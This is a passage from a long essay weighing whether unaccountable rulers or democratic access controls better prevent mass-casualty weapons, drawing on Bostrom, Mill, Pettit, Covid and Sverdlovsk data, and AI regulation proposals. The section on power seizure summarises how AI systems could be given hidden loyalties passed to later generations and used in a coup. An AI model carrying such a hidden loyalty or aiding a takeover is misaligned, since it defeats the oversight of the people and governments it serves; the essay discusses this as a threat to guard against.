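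Germany has since protected future generations by democratic means. In 1994, a year after Jonas died, it wrote responsibility towards them into its constitution. In 2021 its constitutional court ruled against a climate law on the ground that people have a right to a future in keeping with human dignity.

### What the rulers would want

One reader of Choussat's essay replied that people like to dominate others as well as having a mild preference for altruism, and that in many people the urge to dominate is much stronger. This is a serious objection, because great wealth makes it easier for a ruler to be cruel as well as generous. A ruler who wants his subjects fed and also wants them to worship him can have both. The reader found the comparison with North Korea especially strange. The country's weapons protect its rulers from foreigners, but its citizens have nothing with which to threaten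 those rulers, and the reader believes that such threats sustain democracy.

Choussat, however, has offered some evidence that norms among powerful people restrain abuse. An executive or engineer at Google could ruin the lives of most of its users by revealing what the company knows about them, yet this very rarely happens. But Google's employees also face prosecution, lawsuits and dismissal, so we can infer little from their good behaviour about how they would act if no court or employer could punish them.

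Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that such complete security would improve a ruler. Herd believes that competing for power corrupts people and that holding it securely "purifies" them. Past rulers risked death if they lost power, which gave them reasons to be brutal, and flatterers kept them ignorant. A ruler with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have no rivals to fear, could get honest advice by asking for it, and would gain nothing from exploiting anybody. Over decades or centuries, somebody with slightly more goodwill than malice should become a better person. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that a truly horrible person ends up in control at 1 to 10 per cent.

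No ruler has ever been that secure, so Herd has to extrapolate from general psychology. The essay's historical evidence is thin, and its account of Russian serfdom rests entirely on answers from two AI models. Herd argues that most of the suffering under dictators came from incompetence, ignorance and greed, and that a ruler with a superintelligent adviser would have none of these failings. One commenter answered that harming people for a small profit is ordinary evil, and compared the argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried".

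Even if Herd's estimates are right, a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a lasting horror is worth accepting only if the alternative is worse. Herd thinks that giving everyone a superintelligence would be worse, but that waiting to build one until people understand it better would be safer than either. Herd would also rather have a small group that took direction from the public than a single ruler.

### A government that never ends

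No tyranny has yet proved permanent, but the economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more (*The totalitarian threat*, 2008, quoted by Caplan on Econlib, 2008). Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about one chance in 20,000 each year. Caplan admits that the figure involves guesswork. It also covers futures in which nobody tries to build a world authority, so the probability should be higher if somebody does. He warns that people who turn to world government as protection against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for this greater threat.

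Caplan argued on Econlib in 2005 that totalitarian regimes are most vulnerable when power passes to a new leader. A regime with freer neighbours must let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall behind its rivals, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no neighbours, so it would not face this choice. The Cato Institute points out that its subjects also could not "vote with their feet", because they would have nowhere to go.

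Technology could solve the succession problem too. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, cite Caplan for the view that life-extending drugs would help a totalitarian regime more than its opponents. An AI that kept enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death might make a successor unnecessary.

A permanent government could do great harm even without a cruel ruler. Bostrom himself warns that a world government could be a "single point of failure", and that it could drift away from the public interest because it would be even further from ordinary people than national governments are. Its mistakes would also last longer. When one country adopts a disastrous policy today, its citizens can usually see that another country is doing better, but under a world government they would have no other country to compare with.

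Rakić and Ćirković object to the trade on moral grounds. They regard freedom as an essential part of being human, so they think an illiberal strategy for survival already inflicts some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Their argument is most convincing if the tyranny is permanent. The usual definition of an existential catastrophe includes both human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so an endless tyranny could qualify. A thirty-year dictatorship would be terrible, but the survivors could recover from it.

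Rakić and Ćirković call the choice between extinction and totalitarianism a trilemma, because people could avoid both through voluntary moral enhancement. This third option is weak against lone attackers, who are the people least likely to volunteer. Rakić and Ćirković are right to look for a third option, but a more promising one would have to work on people who refuse to cooperate.

### How a protector could seize power

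Even if people could choose a benevolent monopolist, somebody else might take over the monopoly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) describes how this could happen. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whom advanced AI could replace with systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could also give its systems a hidden loyalty, which they would pass on to each new generation until the military put one in charge of its weapons. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack the army's robots. They might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

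Forethought considers the risk of an AI-enabled coup significantly higher when a single project develops the most advanced AI, but Choussat's plan requires a decisive lead. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups. It also advises them to buy military AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to take power. The analysis assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. Nobody has yet attempted a coup with such AI, so there is no record for estimating how often one would succeed.

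Amodei takes the danger from individuals very seriously and expects that a biological attack could kill millions, but he thinks people should worry "likely substantially more" about the use of AI to seize or hold power. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, though he calls it awkward to include his own industry. He does not calculate either risk, and readers may wonder whether the head of an American AI company can judge that order impartially.

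Amodei also remarks that even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. He is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI but sees some chance of it here. If he is right, democracies could work with dictatorships to prevent such attacks without becoming more like them.

### Terrorism and type of government

The proposal assumes that rulers whom nobody can remove would be better at preventing mass-casualty harm. Existing dictatorships provide some evidence, although most of the research is about ordinary terrorism, in which an attack typically kills a few people or none.

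Quan Li, in *Does Democracy Promote or Reduce Transnational Terrorist Incidents?* (2005), examined separate features of democracy across about 119 countries between 1975 and 1997. Countries with greater democratic participation had fewer transnational terrorist attacks, while those with tighter institutional limits on the executive had more. Dictatorship removes both, so its overall effect could be to increase or reduce attacks.

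In *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (2006), Alberto Abadie used a risk agency's ratings of 186 countries and found that the risk of terrorism was highest in countries with an intermediate level of political freedom, and lower in both very free and highly authoritarian ones. In *Autocracies and Terrorism* (2013), Matthew Wilson and James Piazza found that one-party states suffered fewer attacks than either military dictatorships or democracies. They suggest that a ruling party can win over potential opponents as well as repress them.

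A stable one-party state may therefore be safer from terrorism than many democracies. It is hard to say how much safer, because researchers usually count attacks from news reports, and a censored press reports fewer of them. A democracy that gave up elections could not count on gaining this advantage, because it might become a military dictatorship or spend years in the intermediate range where Abadie found the most risk.

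These studies also provide little evidence about attacks that kill thousands or millions. The deadliest terrorist attack in history, on September 11, killed nearly 3,000 people, and a single event is not enough to compare types of government. Informers and checkpoints may stop a car bomb but miss someone working quietly in a laboratory, and a government can also create the danger itself.

### Sverdlovsk

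The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. This remained the official account until 1992, when President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

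The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat explanation plausible, then led a team to the city. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that at least 66 people had died. The team worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind on 2 April, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

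Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the outbreak ended. A leak of a contagious agent such as smallpox, which the Soviet programme also worked on, could have been far worse. The Soviet state had all the powers of secrecy and surveillance that the proposal would give a government, and it used them to hide the weapons from the world and the cause of the illness from the victims' doctors.

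Democracies have also had deadly leaks. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox after an outbreak in the building where a laboratory kept the virus. The British government set up an inquiry and published its report two years later. The comparison covers only two accidents, but it illustrates how accountability can make it harder for a government to conceal its failures.

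A dictatorship with a monopoly on destructive capability can also lose control of its weapons if its hold on power weakens. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch.

### Covid-19

Covid-19 tested how well governments could contain a disease that was already spreading. Reported deaths are a poor way to compare them, because governments differ in how many deaths they detect and admit to. Excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal times, are harder to hide. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.4 million reported Covid-19 deaths. It estimated more than a million in Russia, about three and a half times the official toll.

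Democracies were among both the best and the worst performers. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected over those two years, while Peru had one of the highest rates in the world and the United States had more than 900,000 excess deaths. Dictatorships tended to impose stricter rules. But *Democracy, Culture, and Contagion* (2020), a comparison of 111 countries by Carl Benedikt Frey, Chinchih Chen and Giorgio Presidente, found that rules of equal strictness reduced people's movements about 20 per cent more in democracies.

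China's response to Covid-19 shows both the abilities and the failings of an authoritarian government. On 30 December 2019 the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in Wuhan about a new illness, and a few days later the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. The government then contained the virus for almost three years, which few other countries managed, giving most of its people time to be vaccinated.

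China abruptly abandoned its zero-COVID controls in December 2022 and at first reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals. Hong Xiao and colleagues, in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (2023), estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the following two months. They had to rely on university obituaries and internet searches, and their estimates ranged from about 0.7 million to 4.4 million. The central estimate is about 1.3 deaths per thousand inhabitants, less than half the American rate for 2020 and 2021 alone. China's controls probably saved many lives, but its suppression of early warnings may have led to deaths worldwide.

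In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared how 177 countries fared. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, while scores for pandemic preparedness predicted little. The correlation doesn't prove that trust caused the difference, but it suggests that controlling a disease depends a good deal on willing cooperation, which a ruler cannot simply order.

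### Killing by governments

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He attributed about 138 million to totalitarian governments, 29 million to other authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database records roughly 400,000 deaths in terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2017.

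Some of Rummel's totals are too high. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, several times what many historians now estimate from its archives. But even if his figure for undemocratic governments were four times too high, it would still be about 100 times the number of deaths in the terrorism database. The two sources cover different years and use different definitions, but neither difference could explain a gap that large.

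These figures do not settle whether the trade is worth making. Terrorists have killed relatively few people partly because they lacked the means, and the proposal's supporters expect that to change. By Rummel's count, undemocratic governments killed about 1.9 million people a year. At that rate, it would take them more than 600 years to kill 1.2 billion, the number of deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation. Someone could accept Rummel's count and still choose a dictatorship if they were certain that such a disaster was coming and that only a dictatorship could prevent it. If individuals could kill only thousands or tens of thousands a year, the dictatorship would be the greater danger.

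### Whether anyone has to choose

Choussat's argument supports a monopoly on certain weapons much better than it supports rulers nobody can remove. Democracies already maintain such monopolies. In the United States, private citizens may not own nuclear weapons and the president can order their use without anyone else's approval, but voters can replace the president. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Choussat offers as an example of central enforcement, inspects nuclear sites and answers to its member states. To complete the argument for non-democratic control, Choussat would have to show that an elected government cannot keep dangerous weapons out of private hands.

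Bostrom's argument calls for the power to stop acts that an overwhelming majority of people strongly oppose, such as the destruction of a city. A government does not need to escape democratic control to prevent something that nearly all voters want prevented. Supporters of the trade might reply that voters would reject the necessary measures, at least before a first attack. Voters might reasonably object to particular methods, but a government that had to persuade them would have a reason to look for less intrusive ones.

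The trade is harder to avoid between countries, because a powerful state might force its precautions on a weaker one that refused to take any. The weaker country's citizens could not vote out the powerful state's leaders, even if that state were a democracy. Shared institutions could reduce this problem. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes that an international network of laboratories research safe and defensive AI, so that no single centre controls it. Bengio was writing about AI systems that pursue harmful goals, and such a network could not by itself make an unwilling government police its own territory.

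Choussat also concedes that several ordinary measures together might largely solve the problem of biological weapons. The essay's examples are monitoring wastewater, screening DNA orders and checking customers' identities, all of which an elected government can require by law. Choussat doubts whether anything similar would work against every other weapon a superintelligence might invent. This doubt is a reason to prepare for unfamiliar dangers, but it is too general to show that democratic methods will fail against any particular one.

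Accepting non-democratic control would be a real choice if a weapon could kill millions and an unaccountable ruler could stop it, but no regulation or defence that voters would accept could. Nobody has shown that all three conditions hold for any existing technology. A democracy that regulates too little can tighten its rules, although perhaps too late to prevent the first disaster. People who give a ruler permanent power may have no way to take it back if the danger proves smaller than they feared.

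## The argument that regulating access is ordinary democratic government

Possessing the smallpox virus without authorisation has been a federal crime in the United States since 2004, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law takes away a freedom, but hardly anyone would say it made the country less democratic. Elected legislators passed it, courts apply it, and voters can elect other legislators to repeal it.

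Supporters of access control argue that in a democracy the governed make the rules, usually through representatives, and can revise them. A law that keeps the tools of mass killing out of private hands therefore limits freedom without limiting democracy, as traffic law does on a smaller scale. This argument requires that the law leave people the means of changing it, including votes, newspapers, meetings and private conversation. People can campaign against a ban on possessing smallpox without having the virus, but a ban on discussing the disease, or a system that recorded everyone's conversations in case they mentioned it, would make the law harder for voters to undo.

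### Locke and Mill

In section 57 of *The Second Treatise of Civil Government*, first published in 1690, Locke argued that the purpose of law is to preserve and enlarge freedom. He reasoned that "where there is no law, there is no freedom", because a person must be safe from the violence of others to be free, and nobody is safe if everyone may do whatever he likes. He added that a rule that "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices" does not deserve to be called confinement.

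Locke's remark about violence fits weapons laws better than the image of the precipice, because a fence at a cliff protects the walker from his own mistake, while the smallpox law protects everybody else. Each citizen gives up access to a virus that almost nobody wants, and in return faces less danger from the few who do. Locke's claim that law enlarges freedom applied only to laws that serve the general good of the people under them. In section 22 he added that free people live by a standing rule, common to everyone and made by a legislature, and are not subject to another man's arbitrary will. A dictator could ban smallpox in the same words as the smallpox law and still fail that second requirement.

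John Stuart Mill was warier, holding in *On Liberty* (1859) that all restraint is an evil in itself, even when it is justified. He agreed that governments may prevent crimes as well as punish them, but he thought the power to prevent was much easier to abuse. Almost anything a person legitimately does could make some crime easier, so a government could always find an excuse to restrict people's freedom.

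Mill considered this problem through the sale of poisons. If people used poison only for murder, the state could rightly ban it. But poisons also have useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers falls on every other buyer too. He therefore looked for rules that would hinder the murderer and barely trouble anyone else. He accepted warning labels, since any buyer would want to know that the thing is poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because getting one would always be expensive and sometimes impossible. Mill preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact substance and quantity, and the purpose the buyer gave. If there was no prescription, the law might also require a witness.

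Parliament had already passed a similar law, the Arsenic Act of 1851, which made sellers record each purchase and refuse strangers unless a witness was present. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed only men to buy arsenic. Mill wrote to the Home Secretary to protest, and the final act did not contain the clause.

A register deters murderers who fear detection, but it does little against someone who expects to die in the attack or does not mind being caught, and Bostrom worries most about such people. Mill's reasoning still applies to them, but it leads to stricter rules when the possible harm is greater. Suppose, with invented figures, that requiring doctors' certificates for poison would burden 100,000 innocent buyers a year and prevent ten murders, or one for every 10,000 buyers. Now suppose 10,000 laboratories must hold a licence to work with dangerous pathogens, and licensing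 lowers the yearly chance of a release that kills a million people by one in 10,000. The expected saving is 100 lives a year, or one for every 100 laboratories. Someone can therefore consistently accept the pathogen licence while rejecting the poison certificate.

Mill accepted licences in some trades. For alcohol, he preferred to restrict sellers and proven offenders and leave the general public alone. He would have allowed only people of known good conduct to sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and would have let the state withdraw their licences after repeated trouble. He also approved of special restrictions on people who had already been violent while drunk. But he objected to limiting the number of pubs just to make drink harder to get, because that treats all adults as children when only a few misuse alcohol.

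### Interference and domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to tell acceptable restrictions from oppressive ones. The title refers to a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, not to the American party. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a person is dominated when somebody else has the power to interfere with him at will. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master may never give an unwelcome order. The slave is still unfree, because he depends on the master's mood.

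By this test, Choussat's mildly generous rulers would dominate everyone on Earth even if they gave each person a comfortable life and never interfered. A licensing officer interferes with people every day but may dominate nobody, because interference is not domination when the rule is general, the people it affects can contest it, and the public controls those who make it. Pettit later suggested the tough-luck test as a rough check. People who lose out under a law should be able to regard the result as bad luck rather than the work of someone who has power over them and wishes them ill.

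Critics reply that a law that stops people from doing something makes them less free, however democratically it was passed. In the ordinary sense of "free" they are right, but the case for access control does not depend on denying this. A supporter can admit that requiring a licence reduces freedom somewhat and still use Pettit's test to ask whether the requirement puts the applicant in anyone's power.

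The test can be turned into a checklist for any proposed access control:

- The rule is a public law, which people can read before it applies to them.
- It has a narrow target and leaves everything else alone.
- Somebody independent of the officials who enforce it reviews how they do so.
- Anyone who loses a licence or fails to get one can learn the reason and appeal.
- The rule expires, or the legislature has to review it, on a fixed date.

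Regulation is hard to keep narrowly targeted. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritating chemicals on the car door and letterbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman burned her thumb slightly. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty meant to stop poison gas. In 2014 all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn the conviction. Congress had drafted the statute so broadly that prosecutors could apply it to a domestic quarrel, and independent judges had to narrow it.

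A right of appeal does little good if officials keep their reasons secret. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon found the procedure for challenging a place on the American No Fly List unconstitutional, because the government would not tell people whether they were on the list or why. Expiry dates let a legislature keep one rule and drop another. Congress set its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons to expire after ten years and let it lapse in 2004, but it has repeatedly renewed a 1988 law against guns that metal detectors cannot find. A deadlocked legislature could let a vital rule lapse by accident, so for something like smallpox, a compulsory review is safer than automatic expiry.

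Bostrom's Panopticon could meet most of the criteria on this checklist. A parliament could create it by public law, appoint judges to oversee it and vote on it every five years. It fails the requirement for a narrow target because it applies to every person and every conversation.

### A constitutional right with a limit

Even the United States, which protects private weapons more strongly than almost any other democracy, allows bans on the most dangerous ones. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. The Court also limited the right to weapons in common use for lawful purposes and accepted a historical tradition of prohibiting "dangerous and unusual weapons", which leaves private citizens with no plausible constitutional claim to nerve gas.

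The Court has also allowed restrictions on dangerous people. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), it upheld, by eight votes to one, a law that disarms people under certain domestic violence restraining orders. A judge had found that Zackey Rahimi was a credible threat to his former partner, and the ban lasted only as long as the order. The restriction resembles Mill's rule for people who become violent when drunk.

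The *Heller* test has a serious flaw when applied to new technology, as Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent. If someone invents a useful but very dangerous weapon, legislators must ban it at once, because the constitution will protect it after it comes into common use. A legislature that waits for evidence of harm may act too late. The precedent also concerns physical weapons. A government that wants to restrict information, or perhaps software, must contend with the right to free speech, where the courts recognise no general exception for the dangerous and unusual.

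### Weapons control as protection for limited government

In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum describe the relationship between liberty and security as a hostile symbiosis, in which each depends on the other and can also destroy it. They reject the familiar view that more of one means less of the other. People will not speak freely at a public meeting if somebody is likely to bomb it, or if the police record the name of everyone who attends. Some security measures therefore increase liberty, and others reduce it without making anyone much safer.

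A state cannot supervise every person who might attack, so Wittes and Blum would have it rely partly on the companies that run networks and sell powerful tools. A rule for a few hundred sellers is easier to write, enforce and review than a rule for 300 million buyers. Hammond warns that invasive monitoring may then move to the companies, so the checklist has to apply to their employees as well as to officials. Wittes and Blum are more willing than Mill to accept surveillance, so their book is better support for the general claim that democracies may regulate destructive capability than for access control in particular.

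Daniel Deudney, who coined the word omniviolence, argues that restricting weapons capable of mass killing is a way to keep government limited. He makes this argument in "Omniviolence, Arms Control, and Limited Government" (2010), a chapter in *The Limits of Constitutional Democracy*. In his broader theory, people need protection from both the violence of anarchy and that of an overmighty state. Nuclear weapons increase both dangers because they expose everybody to sudden destruction and concentrate power in a president who may have minutes to decide and no time to consult Congress. If the capacity for mass killing spreads to small groups, governments will have further reasons for secrecy and control.

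In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig contrasts Deudney's theory with the view that only an authoritative world state can end the nuclear danger. Deudney proposes a liberal order of mutual restraint, balanced power and strong arms control institutions, in which states bind one another without creating a ruler over them all. He developed the theory mainly for states with nuclear weapons, and it applies imperfectly to individuals, who do not sign treaties and whose workshops are much harder to count than missile silos. But governments can promise each other to control private holders of destructive capability. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must already make its prohibitions binding on their own citizens and let inspectors into private chemical plants.

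### Transparency first, then targeted rules

AI is the hardest current case for this approach, because legislators have to write rules for capabilities that change every few months. In January 2026, Amodei proposed regulating AI in stages. Companies would first have to disclose how they test their most advanced models and what they find. As the evidence showed which dangers were real, legislators would write narrow rules against them. He thought it might soon be time for rules on biological weapons.

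He wanted to start with disclosure because early rules tend to aim at the wrong thing. Anthropic had found this with its own voluntary safety policy, where lines that seemed important beforehand turned out to be silly. Forcing such rules on companies that doubt the danger would waste their time and discredit later laws. California and New York had already passed the kind of transparency laws he wanted, and both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

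Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the first stage was over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that advanced models posed serious risks to computer security, and he expected biological risks to follow. He now compared AI to aircraft and asked for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

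Much of Amodei's proposal fits the checklist. The power would come from a public law and cover only the four risks. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies with either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Independent testers would examine the models. Amodei also asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay does not describe an appeal process or set an expiry date. Both deserve as much attention as the tests, because a government that can stop a company from releasing its main product could use that power to punish its critics.

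By the autumn, Amodei (2026) was calling for slower progress in AI, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and for outside evaluators who would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also put speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. In less than a year, his proposal had grown from disclosure to limits on the pace of research.

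This can be read as the staged method working, since the rules tightened as evidence arrived. It also shows the weakness that Breyer identified in *Heller*. Amodei himself wrote in June that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. Waiting for evidence is reasonable if the first evidence is a worrying test result or a minor incident, and if the state can still withdraw the technology afterwards. Waiting is much riskier with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because no later law can recall the copies.

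Amodei also runs one of the companies he wants the state to regulate. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the race between companies but denies that the industry can restrain itself. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a strong objection to voluntary promises, and it supports a binding law, provided the legislature does more than copy a company's draft.

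Companies' drafts also differ on the most important point, which is whether the government can block a model's release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's June 2026 plan of the same title. The plan would require a federal agency to evaluate powerful models before release, but the agency could not block their release, and the company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The plan never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. It would also replace state laws, and Khan warns that if Congress did this before the federal tests existed, there would be no working rules in the meantime.

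Legislators have started to write their own proposals for regulating AI. In July 2026 a bipartisan group of representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's own requests have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. On the democratic view, legislators are entitled to turn him down, even if he is right about the danger.

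### Bad majorities, secrets and foreign countries

One objection to the claim that access control limits freedom without limiting democracy is that voters can choose oppressive rules. A majority can easily restrict other people. In 1851, when no woman could vote for Parliament, a clause in the arsenic bill would have taken from women a right that men would have kept. If democratic approval were all that mattered, the clause would have been acceptable as soon as enough men supported it.

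The clause fails Pettit's test because it was not general and the women it affected had little means of contesting it. He also wants constitutions to prevent a simple majority from changing some laws. Supporters of access control can therefore explain why some popular laws are oppressive, and they can give the victims courts, appeals and expiry dates to fight them with. This answers the objection in principle but only partly in practice, because supporters cannot promise that the victims will win. In *Korematsu*, the judges upheld the policy they should have struck down, and the remedy came decades later.

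Secrecy is another difficulty, because citizens cannot properly judge a rule if the reasons for it are too dangerous to publish. In 1979 the American government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. About six months later, another publication printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked largely from public sources and wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing debate about nuclear policy.

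Voters rarely need the technical details, however. They can decide whether private companies should handle enriched uranium without knowing how to build a bomb. The transparency laws in California and New York reflect this, and Amodei notes that they do not force companies to reveal which steps in making a biological weapon their models refuse to explain. Voters do need evidence about how likely the danger is and how well the rule works. Officials and companies may hide that too, out of embarrassment or for profit. Khan observes that under OpenAI's plan, each company would write its own safety report and decide what to leave out to protect security or trade secrets. Khan suggests giving a regulator the full version and having somebody rule on disputed omissions. Courts and legislative committees can review state secrets in a similar way, in closed sessions.

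These arrangements answer most of the objection, but they ask voters to trust representatives who have seen information that voters cannot see. They fail in a case like Bostrom's easy nukes, where a democracy would have to defend a law confiscating batteries without explaining the reason for it, because the explanation would tell everyone how to destroy a city.

The position has no complete answer to the third objection, that national law cannot bind other countries. Even if the United States licensed every laboratory within its borders, a virus released from an unlicensed laboratory abroad could still kill Americans. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would adopt compatible rules and share advanced chips only with one another, which would give other states reasons to join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Such a coalition could spread good rules widely,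 but a government that valued its independence more than chips could stay out.

In 2004 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. This applies access control to the whole world without creating a world government. But only fifteen governments voted on it, several of them undemocratic, and all five permanent members had nuclear weapons. States also vary widely in how well they can carry it out, and a poor country may pass the required law but have too few inspectors to enforce it. Richer countries can pay for more inspectors if the poorer country's government consents, and this gives no foreign government power over the poorer country's citizens.

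## What the comparison with traffic law shows

A car can kill several people in seconds, and most adults in rich countries may drive one. Democracies dealt with the danger by licensing drivers, registering vehicles, setting speed limits and usually requiring insurance. Some people objected, including a Washington state senator who opposed compulsory seat belts in 1985 on the ground that freedom was more important than life itself. But hardly anyone thinks that making drivers stop at red lights turns a country into a tyranny. Supporters of access control can therefore cite traffic law as evidence that a free society can regulate ordinary people's use of deadly things.

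Hobbes made a version of this comparison in chapter 30 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he compared laws to hedges planted along a road "not to stop travellers, but to keep them in the way." He thought a law was good only if the people needed it and could understand it, and he dismissed unnecessary laws as "traps for money".

Hobbes is an awkward source for democrats, though, because he defended an absolute sovereign and believed that no law could be unjust, since the subjects had authorised whatever the sovereign did. His comparison of laws to hedges explains how a law can guide people without confining them, but it applies to a dictator's laws as well as a democracy's.

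Much of traffic law, like the hedge and the fence at Locke's precipice, protects travellers from their own mistakes. Drivers keep to their own side of the road mainly because they might die if they didn't. Such rules don't stop someone who wants to kill. No speed limit would have stopped the man who killed 86 people with a rented lorry on the seafront in Nice in 2016.

### Counting red lights

In his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, the philosopher Charles Taylor compared traffic lights with a ban on religion to argue that we cannot measure freedom by counting restrictions. As Doyle (2020) explains in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty*, many believers worship once a week and stop at traffic lights several times a day, but they would mind a ban on their religion far more than the traffic lights. Taylor concluded that some freedoms matter more than others because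 they serve more important purposes.

Doyle replies that Taylor miscounted. Religion can govern a person's clothes, work, schooling and thoughts at every hour of the day, so banning it removes a huge number of freedoms. He asks readers to imagine a red light that people had to obey before every step, and that could stay red for a day. Most of those people would soon care more about the light than about religion.

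Access controls can be judged by how much the restricted activity matters to people and how much of their lives the restriction affects. A ban on keeping smallpox prohibits something most people have no reason to do, and doesn't affect the rest of their lives. Bostrom's freedom tag does badly on both counts because it records people constantly, including conversations they care about. A rule against asking an AI model certain questions about biology is harder to judge. It might affect a user only once a year, but it restricts learning, which matters more than crossing a junction without waiting.

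Other philosophers have debated the same example, comparing London with communist Albania, which suppressed religion but had few traffic lights. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski imagines that red lights prevent 18,623,545 acts in a year while denying people the vote prevents only 42,658. He thinks such totals miss what people value about liberty. In *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom*, Lester replies that nobody needs an exact unit of freedom to see that Albania was less free than London, because the size of a restriction depends partly on how much it matters to the victim. Theorists still disagree about how to count and weigh a person's options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*.

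Albania's actual history makes the counting look even worse. City AM's *How Albania went from Europe’s socialist poorhouse to a narco-state* reports that the communist country had only 1,265 cars, none of them privately owned, and no traffic lights as recently as the early 1990s. Albanians met no red lights because they had no cars of their own. A government that judged its access controls by how rarely they inconvenienced anyone could make the same mistake, since a total ban produces no queues or rejected applications.

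### People who may not drive

Even a justified restriction can be hard on the person it restricts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considered an epileptic who may never have hurt anyone, but whom others forbid to drive because a seizure at the wheel might kill somebody. Driving is an ordinary activity, and losing it is a serious disadvantage. Nozick therefore held that the people made safer by the ban must compensate the epileptic for that disadvantage, for example by helping with taxi fares. Nozick did not extend the principle to someone who enjoys playing Russian roulette on other people, because nobody needs to do that to live a normal life.

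By this standard, the state owes nothing to a person who wants to keep smallpox at home. A biologist who loses her career because a licensing officer considers her a risk is much more like the epileptic. So is a small laboratory that closes because it cannot afford the guards a new law requires. Licensing laws rarely compensate such people. The cost of compensating them would give legislators a reason to keep the restrictions narrow.

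Nozick also asked why a state should prohibit dangerous acts when it could allow them and make the people responsible compensate their victims afterwards. Part of his answer was that people who knew anyone might attack them would live in fear, even if they were certain of full compensation. Car accidents cause little fear of this kind, and drivers' insurance can pay for most of the damage. If an attack killed a million people, compensation of only $1 million per victim would come to $1 trillion, and the attacker might be dead.

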